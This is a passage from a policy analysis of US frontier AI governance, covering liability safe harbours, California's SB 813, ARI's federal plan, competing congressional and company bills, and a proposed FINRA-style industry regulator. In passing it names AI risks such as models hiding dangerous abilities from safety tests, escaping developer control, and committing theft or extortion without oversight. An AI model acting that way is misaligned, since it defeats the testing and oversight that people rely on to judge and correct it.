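The Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills offer much more, because product liability lawsuits can cost far more than a regulator's fine. In return, firms would give the attorney general a data sheet listing the system's intended uses, training datasets, foreseeable risks and results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This information could help officials set requirements later, even if the safe harbour did little to improve safety directly.

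One objection to most of these measures is that they reward firms for following a standard, not for helping to write it. The Texas defence is also weak evidence for letting private bodies write the rules, because NIST, a government agency, developed its framework under a 2020 Act of Congress.

Supporters can reply that if compliance with a standard determines who wins in court, firms will want a say in its next edition, though they may use that say to argue for an easier standard. A legislature could instead reward help with drafting directly, by protecting only firms that supply engineers or test results to the body writing the standard. But small companies might not be able to spare the staff, and the largest developers would gain even more influence over the text. Copyright and children's privacy laws offered protection for following standards that industry had yet to write, and their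 results are a better guide than either side's predictions.

Ball can partly avoid the objection, because he wants independent certifiers to write the standards and needs developers only to follow them. But the certifiers would still need to know what developers know, and he expects some of their staff to come from the AI industry. He suggests requiring these staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience.

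The other objection is that "industry best practices" may have no settled meaning. In the Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills, the phrase governs how developers test their systems, describe the intended uses, manage foreseeable risks and report red-teaming results. A court can compare a firm's conduct with a standard if the industry has agreed on one. Otherwise, lawyers will argue about what the leading firms do. A careful developer will still have to guess what a jury will think, so the safe harbour won't solve the problem that Ball describes.

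A safe harbour for following best practice could also discourage firms from agreeing on anything stricter than what they already do. If courts treat current practice as best practice, the safe harbour works like a customary-practice exemption, and a company earns protection by doing what its competitors do. Suppose this costs the company 5, while following a proposed written standard would cost 15. The standard would give it no additional protection and might become the new test of best practice, so the company has good reason to vote against it. A court could avoid this by reading "best" to mean the practice of the most careful developer rather than the typical one, but firms can't count on either reading. The easiest solution is for an official to designate the standards that qualify, as New York's S 1169 would do, or to make protection depend on a certificate, as Ball proposes.

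### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. By 26 March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced the text with a scheme much like Ball's, in which the attorney general would designate private certifiers. The legal effect of satisfying a certifier or auditor then changed several times:

| Version | Legal effect | Who designates certifiers or auditors |
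|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Affirmative defence to injury and property damage claims | Attorney general |
| 1 May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Attorney general |
| 5 January 2026 | None | A new state commission |
| July 2026 committee amendments | An audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using the commission's criteria |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | The same | Government Operations Agency |

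The March 2025 version of the bill protected developers more than Ball's proposal would. His safe harbour would cover only misuse by others and exclude gross negligence. The bill gave developers a defence against any claim for injury or property damage caused by a certified model, unless the claimant alleged intentional misconduct, so even a grossly negligent developer could have used it.

The bill's checks on certifiers were also weak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the bill set no threshold for how independent of the industry a certifier had to be, and that each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify, and named itself as one of them. This gives a legislature good reason to want someone else to check certifiers' independence, though it doesn't refute the argument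 for private certifiers.

The committee's analysis criticised the protection on the grounds that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause. The committee nevertheless approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 on 29 April 2025. Two days later McNerney amended it, and the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the new version as creating a rebuttable presumption. The timing suggests that the committee may have required a weaker defence in return for its support.

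The bill then stalled in the Appropriations Committee, which held it on 23 May, according to the legislative tracking service Plural Policy. When it returned in January 2026, McNerney had replaced the attorney general's role with a state commission and removed the presumption entirely. The California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis from that month lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions, although its section on costs still refers to the old presumption. Neither that analysis nor the later Assembly analysis explains why the presumption was removed.

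One plausible reason is cost. The Appropriations Committee expected the attorney general's department to need money to designate certifiers, and thought the presumption might lead to more lawsuits and more complicated ones. Another is opposition from people who wanted to preserve the right to sue. The lists of supporters and opponents point towards the second. In January 2026 the only recorded supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, while the opponents included the Consumer Attorneys of California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Children's Advocacy Institute. By July none of those three was listed as an opponent, and several safety and consumer groups supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). McNerney had changed much else in the bill by then, so the liability protection may not have been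 their only objection.

The bill doesn't seem to have lost much industry support when the protection was removed, because it had little to begin with. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, opposed the new certification scheme even when the bill included the full affirmative defence. Perhaps its members feared that courts would come to treat the voluntary certificate as a standard everyone had to meet, or thought developers faced too little liability for the defence to be worth having. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained in January 2026 that the bill "lacks clear incentives", but it still opposed the bill in July.

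The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 when it still included the commission. It approved the final version, which had neither the commission nor the liability protection, 37 to 0.

### What incentive remains

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 together with AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The June 2026 version of SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 became law, but the final text dropped that condition. The registry responds to a complaint by industry groups opposed to AB 1405, who said the existing market for AI audits was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct.

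Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating independent verification organisations. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

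Developers get very little legal benefit from using designated organisations. The Assembly committee added the clause that makes an audit "relevant" to a lawsuit in its July amendments, in response to what it called stakeholder feedback. American courts already admit evidence that a firm followed industry guidelines, so the clause may change little in practice. It refers only to the fact that an audit was performed, and doesn't require a designated organisation to have done it. An audit that found serious faults could help the injured person if the developer had ignored it.

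The statute's wording creates another uncertainty. In the final text, as reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, the clause applies to audits under "a standard identified under this chapter". That was clear enough in July, because the commission was going to publish standards. Under the final law, the agency is to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for auditors and to convene working groups to help identify standards, so it is less clear when a court would treat a standard as "identified".

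A developer that ignores the framework risks little, since the law creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard. D is therefore roughly equal to U in the participation condition. The July version also offered a reputational reward through an advanced safety standard that let developers show they had exceeded the minimum, but that standard disappeared in August along with the commission.

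SB 813 ended up inviting firms to help with standards without rewarding them for it. The agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. This comes closer to rewarding participation than the Texas defence does, but only because a place in a working group gives a company some influence. That influence would matter more if audits became compulsory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, told CIO Dive that she expects the laws to lead to "more required or expected audits". A developer that agrees with her has good reason to send its engineers early, while the agency is still writing its criteria.

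Some leading developers already accept compulsory audits without legal protection in return. By July 2026 the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to pay for an annual independent audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and its summary of the bill mentions no safe harbour. On the day Newsom signed SB 813, OpenAI also said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. Their support weakens the claim that developers need protection from lawsuits before they will accept outside scrutiny. But the Illinois audits mainly check whether a developer has met the law's requirements, including following a safety framework that it wrote itself. Agreeing to that is much easier than agreeing to a common standard that might stop it from releasing a model.

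## The case for duties set by government, with liability left in place

OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois audits helps the case of people who think legislators shouldn't have to offer developers any legal protection in exchange for safety measures. In their view, government should set duties and penalise developers that fail to meet them, and anyone a model injures should still be able to sue.

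Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an American advocacy group, has worked this position out in detail. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* gives six conditions that any federal law should meet:

1. Developers may advise on safety standards but do not write them alone.
2. The standards are compulsory, and a government agency has the final say on them.
3. Models must pass tests before release, and testing continues afterwards.
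4. The law has a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model.
5. Someone independent checks that developers comply. Government does this until a healthy private market exists, and keeps the power to act after that.
6. Federal law overrides state law only narrowly, and compliance creates no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability.

ARI claims that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

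### How ARI would use what developers know

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out a fuller plan. It would apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that escape human control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks, using developers' published commitments, independent research and the government's own tests. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

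Developers would supply much of the knowledge but have no vote, so a reluctant company could not limit the standard to what it was willing to accept. The least willing firms can do that under a two-thirds rule.

The regulator would review the standards on a fixed cycle and could never let the margin of safety fall. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. A developer might welcome this if the safeguard would cost its rivals more. But a developer that wants to be able to drop the safeguard later has a reason not to show that it works. Examiners inside the company would make an existing safeguard hard to hide, but they couldn't find one the company had decided not to build.

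### Why a safe harbour can become a ceiling

ARI rules out a safe harbour for developers but only briefly explains why. The main objections to a safe harbour are the two that the California Senate Judiciary Committee raised against SB 813, about care and compensation.

The effect on care depends on how strict the standard is. A company that meets it has to pay for any further safety work and no longer gains from having fewer lawsuits, so what legislators intended as a minimum can become a maximum. These figures are invented:

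| Spending on safety | Expected harm | Company's total cost if it pays for all harm | Company's total cost if it pays for a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| 10 | 35 | 45 | 18.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| 30 | 14 | 44 | 33.5 |

If the company pays for all the harm it causes, it does best by spending 20 on safety. If the law adds a safe harbour for companies that meet a standard costing 10, the company spends only 10, because it then owes nothing for any harm it causes. Expected harm rises from 20 to 35, and injured people bear all of it.

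A stricter standard has the opposite effect. If compliance costs 30, the company would rather comply and owe nothing than spend 20 and expect a total cost of 40. Harm falls to 14. The ceiling argument is therefore an argument against weak standards, and it is most convincing when the companies that want the protection also write the standard.

The last column is a harder case for opponents of safe harbours. If injured people recover only a quarter of their losses, perhaps because they can't prove which model was responsible, the company does best by spending nothing. Expected harm is then 60, and injured people bear 45 of it. With a safe harbour for a standard costing 10, the company would spend 10 to avoid an expected 15 in liability. Expected harm would fall to 35, so injured people would lose less overall even though none of them received compensation. Ball's case is strongest when liability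 works about this badly.

A safe harbour gives little incentive to a company that has little to fear from the courts. If meeting the standard cost 20, the company would refuse and risk paying 15 in damages. A government duty to spend 20 would reduce the harm to 20, of which injured people would bear 15. If liability worked perfectly, the duty would change nothing, because the company would have spent 20 anyway. Combining the two makes sense because the duty protects people when lawsuits are rare, and liability gives companies a reason to do more when officials have set the duty too low. This assumes that officials can find the right level and enforce it.

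Under ordinary negligence law, too, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. But a court decides what was reasonable after the accident, when it can look at what the company knew. A company that can't predict the court's view has reason to take more care than it thinks the court will require.

Leaving liability in place also matters when risks change. Suppose a standard written in January requires certain tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and in June researchers discover that models can hide dangerous abilities from those tests. Until the standard was revised, a safe harbour tied to the January text would protect a developer that ignored the discovery. In an ordinary negligence case, the developer would have to explain why it did nothing. Tying the protection to the current version of a standard, as Ohio does, would still protect that developer between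 revisions.

Developers would still get some legal benefit from following a federal standard, because ARI's rule would let them tell a jury that they had met it. This falls short of what Ball wants, because the jury could still decide that the standard was too low.

Keeping liability doesn't guarantee compensation after a catastrophe either, because a developer can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a lawsuit after a biological attack or a loss of control doesn't undo the event. That is a reason for duties that apply before release as well as liability afterwards.

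### The federal proposals

Congress had passed no federal law on frontier AI safety by the start of December 2026, but several proposals were competing for its attention:

- **The Great American AI Act** is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, H.R. 9925, is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. Obernolte introduced it in July with Trahan as a cosponsor.
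- **OpenAI's blueprint** appeared on 2 June. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has gone through it provision by provision.
- **Anthropic's draft bill** became public on 16 October, when Politico published a copy that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it.

Google also has a proposal, built around an industry body. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks.

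The table compares the four texts with ARI's plan. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

| Text | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a release | Developers' liability | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI writes voluntary standards; Commerce can set minimum ones | Licensed private verifiers | Nobody directly, though courts can order compliance | Common-law claims remain | Overrides laws aimed at model development, for three years |
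| FRONTIER Act | Commerce sets minimum requirements for developers' frameworks | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce | No safe harbour | Overrides duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, working with developers | CAISI before release, private auditors every year | Nobody | No "blanket safe harbors" | Overrides laws on the same frontier risks |
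| Anthropic's draft | Mostly the statute, with little rulemaking | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Summaries mention no shield | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| ARI's plan | A federal regulator | Government examiners, possibly joined later by private verifiers | Senior officials, then a court | No safe harbour or presumption | States may go further |

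The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give officials less control over standards than the table might suggest. Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would review them every year. But the bill's test of adequate safety is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is far too general to guide an engineer. Private verifiers would propose the benchmarks and methods for applying this test, and Commerce would approve those proposals when it licensed the verifiers. Commerce could also set minimum requirements for the assessments, but much of the technical content would still originate with private bodies, as in Ball's scheme.

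The bill would require a licensed verifier only for the largest developers, defined as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. A company that refused an assessment, withheld information or failed to report would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill has no separate fine for a company that receives a bad report and does little about it, although Commerce's regulations could require corrective action.

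### Immunity for the auditors

None of the texts appears to offer developers the safe harbour that Ball proposed. Even OpenAI's blueprint is fairly close to ARI's position on this point, but Khan finds its wording incomplete. OpenAI would preserve accountability for "severe harms" but doesn't define them. It also leaves open what standard of care would apply, and whether compliance would give developers a safe harbour or only count as evidence of care. Ruling out "blanket" safe harbours also leaves room for partial ones.

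Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would instead protect the licensed verifiers that check developers. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the statute that protects makers of pandemic vaccines. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be held liable.

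Protecting verifiers from lawsuits has a practical purpose, because few organisations would agree to inspect a frontier model for a fee if one mistake could bankrupt them. But an auditor that can't be sued has less reason to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. That gives the verifier a reason to report problems but doesn't compensate injured people.

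ARI would accept limited protection for private verifiers only while government examiners check the same risks. Once the public depends mainly on the private examination, the protection would shrink. This proposal is more convincing than permanent immunity, though verifiers may be hard to attract with protection they know will shrink.

### Who could stop a release

The sharpest disagreement is about what happens when an evaluator finds something dangerous. It might discover, for example, that a model already on the market can give detailed help with making a pathogen, and that the risk is imminent.

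- **FRONTIER Act.** The verifier must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the company to withdraw the model, after giving it a chance to fix the problem if there is time. This provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the courts can't review it in that period except on constitutional grounds. A final order lasts 90 days, is renewable, and is open to challenge in court.
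- **Anthropic's draft.** The evaluator must also tell Commerce within 72 hours, but Commerce has to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
- **ARI's plan.** A senior official can order a halt at once. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court, and stays in force for a limited time while the court decides.
- **OpenAI's blueprint.** CAISI can recommend changes, but the company decides what to do and publishes its response.

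OpenAI's approach also has a weakness in pre-release evaluation. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models by a deadline, and if it ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also recognises that the design has a legitimate aim, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

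Anthropic has narrowed its position. In June it proposed a regime like the one for aircraft, in which government could block or reverse the release of models that failed tests. Its October draft would allow a halt only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

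Critics objected to those numbers, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same ones. It covers more causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons and models that commit theft or extortion without human oversight. The bigger difference is that the Secretary could act before having to defend the decision.

Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer a judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose comments appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on both rulemaking and emergency powers. He adds that even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the emergency powers if they didn't trust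 the president to use them responsibly.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The draft would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce would need a judge's approval. But the FRONTIER Act has a similar limit, since its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim's objection is therefore stronger against the need for a judge's approval than against the limit on other agencies.

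### Whether federal law should override the states

Developers dislike following different rules in different states, and all four federal texts would override some state law. Khan warns that Congress could cancel state AI laws on the day it passed a federal one, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests on which the federal rules depend. California's existing duties could disappear before anything equivalent replaced them.

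That would also affect whether companies agree to stricter standards. While Congress is divided, much of the threat of regulation (p in the participation condition) comes from state legislatures. A federal law that removed their power to regulate AI without creating strong duties would lower p for every developer. It could also lower liability if courts read it as displacing state injury claims.

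The Great American AI Act would guard against this by preserving common-law remedies, including product liability, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act keeps state laws that apply generally and don't target AI developers, which probably includes negligence, but it doesn't name common-law claims. If a court found that a developer should have tested a model differently, the developer could argue that the court was imposing a new duty. ARI wants Congress to protect these claims expressly.

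Under ARI's plan, complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Anthropic had taken a similar public position in June, when it wrote that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. After critics argued that its October draft didn't meet that condition, the company told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

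The FRONTIER Act's sponsors may no longer agree with each other either. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, so she may need him less when the new Congress begins in January. The current bill will lapse then unless both houses pass it first.

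### Whether government could write good standards

The strongest objection to this position is that officials don't know enough. Developers can outbid government for the best researchers, and a regulator that has to learn from the companies it supervises may end up with their standards anyway. Khan makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, writing that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." Under the blueprint, CAISI would formally write the methods for measuring risk, but it would work them out with the developers and rely on data they supplied.

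ARI replies that developers should advise on the standards but not write them. Developers would explain what they do and what is feasible, and the regulator would check their accounts against independent research and its own examinations. This should help the regulator detect when a developer exaggerates the cost of a safeguard, particularly if a competitor already uses it. It helps less when all the developers overlook the same problem or would all benefit from an easy test.

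Government would also have few companies to examine. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. She argues that private assessors are useful when officials have too many assessments to handle, as in the federal programme for approving cloud services, and that this reason for using them is weak with so few developers. ARI likewise expects government to run short of examiners before it runs short of expertise. Its model is the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks. Private verifiers could take on some of the work later, but government would always do some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills.

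This would take money. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with $15 million now, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Khan thinks salaries and secure computing facilities would constrain it more than the cost of running the tests. She adds that flexible hiring rules speed up recruitment but don't close the pay gap with industry. CAISI would have to hire people from the companies it evaluates, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon they could return to those companies.

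Officials have some knowledge that developers lack. A test of whether a model can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons may depend on classified information about which steps are hardest, and government can use that information without revealing it to a company. Khan notes that CAISI would still need clearances and arrangements for getting the data from other agencies.

These replies make a stronger case that government could check developers than that it could write detailed standards soon. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but Khan says that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks covering much harder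 questions.

A private standards body would face the same gaps in knowledge, but it could revise its text without consulting the public or giving written reasons, as American agencies must when they change a binding rule. Khan regards those requirements as protection against capture by industry. ARI would accept the slower process and rely on emergency orders for dangers that appear between revisions. ARI argues that officials are already preventing releases on criteria they haven't specified, so the alternative to imperfect written standards may be decisions with no published standard.

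## The case for an industry body supervised by government

ARI and the supporters of a supervised industry body agree that safety rules should bind every frontier developer, but disagree about who should write them. Under this third position, developers would write the rules through a private body that the law requires them to join, and a government agency would have to approve the rules. A developer that didn't help write the rules would still have to obey them, so it would have a strong reason to take part.

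Most supporters have the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in mind. FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbroking firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It has more than 3,000 members, because a brokerage has to join before it can trade securities. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA writes its members' rules, inspects them, and can fine them or ban them from the business.

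Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed a similar body for AI in April. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage. A company that tests its models for longer releases them later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping a safety commitment on new models. If the same rule applies to every developer, none of them falls behind by obeying it.

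Compulsory membership would also prevent free-riding, since no developer could stay out while others bore the cost of a standard. Thomas criticises SB 813, which still included a state commission in April, because participation was voluntary and developers had no direct part in writing standards. He also doubts that collective punishment would work in Ball's scheme if some certifiers had few members, because those members would put little pressure on each other.

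The idea predates the current debate. In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Christopher Covino suggested that Congress create a body modelled on the industry one that writes reliability standards for the power grid. He expected AI developers to prefer the status quo at first, but thought they might come to see self-regulation as the lesser evil. That would require them to believe that a worse alternative was likely.

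### Members and governors

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), published in July, sets out a fuller design. Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. The supervising agency would update this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas opposes letting members set the threshold because it determines who pays for compliance and who votes, and established companies would choose one that suited them. The agency could also designate as a member any company that had plainly arranged its affairs to avoid joining.

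Thomas would build the supervising agency around CAISI's work on testing models before release. He rejects the SEC because it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He also thinks no agency can now be independent of politics, since the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Independence would therefore have to come from the industry body's own board. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could dismiss them.

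In April, Thomas wanted to give every member firm a seat on the board. By July he preferred that members elect a smaller number of industry governors, partly to stop any one company from pushing through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Technical staff would draft the rules, and the board would vote on them.

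A reluctant firm would have much less power on this board than on an ordinary standards committee. Under a two-thirds rule among firms, the least willing firms limit how strict a standard can be. On a board split 12 to 10 with simple majority voting, the 12 independent governors could pass a rule that every developer disliked. But if all 10 industry governors voted together, they would need only one independent vote to block a rule by a tie, and only two to pass one.

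The industry would also have a say in choosing the independent governors. A candidate would need majorities of both the sitting independent governors and the industry governors, and the supervising agency could veto anyone they chose. Thomas wants governors whom both groups respect. But six of ten industry governors could reject every candidate they thought too strict, and if two independent seats stayed empty, the independents would lose their majority. Thomas doesn't explain how to break a deadlock. The agency could fill a seat that stayed vacant too long, but that would bring back the political control he is trying to avoid.

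### Why the body might write one set of rules and stop

Members of the body would know more than officials about how to make models safe, but they would have little reason to keep using that knowledge. Without outside pressure, Thomas writes, the body's best strategy would be to "write one set of rules satisfying statutory requirements and then stop." If researchers found that models could hide dangerous abilities from the body's tests, better tests would cost every member money. Members could save that money by keeping the old tests, unless somebody could penalise the body for doing so.

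This is in slight tension with Thomas's argument for compulsory membership. If developers wanted to be more careful and only competition stopped them, a body that bound all of them would keep tightening its rules without any threat. He may be right about both, because a developer can want its rivals to meet a basic standard and still resist paying for anything beyond it. But the more the body needs a threat to keep tightening its rules, the less competition can explain why developers are careless.

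His remedy has four steps:

1. The supervising agency asks the body for a rule on a particular subject.
2. A deadline in the statute starts to run.
3. The body proposes a rule, and the agency decides whether to approve it.
4. If the body misses the deadline or its answer is inadequate, the agency puts its own rule into force.

This would combine the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's power to demand a standard with the SEC's power to change a rule.

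In the earlier worked example, a government rule would cost a firm 100. If the agency can't write its own rule, members avoid that cost however long they delay, so even a cheap new standard would leave them worse off. If there is a 30% chance that the agency will step in, they would rather write a rule costing up to 30 than wait, and at 80% they would accept one costing up to 80. These figures leave out lawsuits, which membership wouldn't prevent. Without the deadline, members could keep the chance of intervention low by repeatedly saying that a draft was nearly finished.

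The threat works only if the agency could carry it out. Thomas wants industry to write the rules mainly because officials lack the expertise, and members will discount a threat from an agency that can't write a usable rule. His proposal to turn CAISI into a full supervising agency should help.

Thomas also wants to stop a politicised agency from taking over the drafting. The agency could make rules only on subjects within the industry body's remit, would have to explain its requests and invite public comment on them, and could end up in court if members disagreed with it. Developers would have plenty of chances to argue that they had responded adequately. Each safeguard is reasonable, but together they could delay the agency's own rule, which would weaken the threat of imposing one.

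Supporters of such bodies also expect them to be quick. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect at once, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger revisions often take a few months. In April, Thomas suggested that updates to AI tests could use the fast route. In July, he wrote that the agency must approve all new rules, because the Constitution limits what private bodies can do without government consent. That would leave the fast route only for changes too small to count as new rules, and a revised test that blocks a valuable model might not qualify.

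### Enforcement, money and foreign models

The body's inspectors would examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Every model, including those that only the developer's own staff use, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would try to agree on a fix. Formal hearings would be rare, and a developer that lost one could appeal to the board, then to the agency, then to a federal court.

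The body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the agency would keep its limited resources for suspensions and large fines. The agency could also enforce the rules directly and penalise the body for failing to enforce them. Thomas also expects members to want enforcement, because a rule costs some firms more than others, and those that can comply cheaply will want their rivals held to it. That is plausible when a rule affects firms differently, but when all the firms are breaking the same rule, none of them has a reason to complain.

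Thomas would fund the body through a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could use its money as leverage. The sellers would pass the cost on to their customers, so foreign developers that rent American data centres would pay too. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the charge. The revenue would let the body pay its engineers about $1 million a year, which Thomas uses as the market rate. The body would also license safety officers inside each company, who would have to sign off on tests and could lose their licences for doing so carelessly.

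Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without getting a vote. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign company's closed model unless the industry body had certified the American version. Open-weight models would need a different arrangement, because their makers may have no business in America to lose. The agency would test these models and register those that passed, and American companies could deploy only the registered ones. Thomas admits a determined individual could still get hold of a foreign model.

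Taking part in the body would therefore give American developers influence over rules that bind competitors who can't take part. They might use that influence to make certification needlessly expensive for foreign firms. The main protection against this is the agency's power to approve or edit rules. Thomas would also give the agency full control of the rules for open-weight models, where American companies with closed models would have an obvious conflict of interest.

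All this would need a statute. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect their cooperation from antitrust law. Government departments could then refuse to buy AI from companies that didn't follow CAISI-approved standards.

### Plans from Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

In June, Google proposed its own version, a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Companies would become members once they had developed a frontier model, with 10²⁶ operations as a temporary test. NIST or the FARO itself would write the permanent test, so members might help decide who joins. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't specify which group would have the majority or which department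 would supervise the body.

Until the FARO had technical standards, each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO confidentially. Once standards existed, audits could test the models themselves. Google sets no deadline for this change, so a developer that prefers the easier audits can keep them by helping to delay the standards. Thomas's deadline is meant to solve this problem.

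Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It would begin with a voluntary review, in which developers share a model with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Industry would provide most of the body's money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design them at first, but the body would later write secret tests of its own so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

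Testing would stay voluntary until the body had shown that its tests were "effective and robust." After that, developers would have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in America. Hassabis doesn't say which official would decide this, or when. During the voluntary phase the body would depend on developers for access and advice, and the better they helped it, the sooner it could block their products. Developers that don't want compulsory testing would therefore have good reason to find fault with the tests during this phase.

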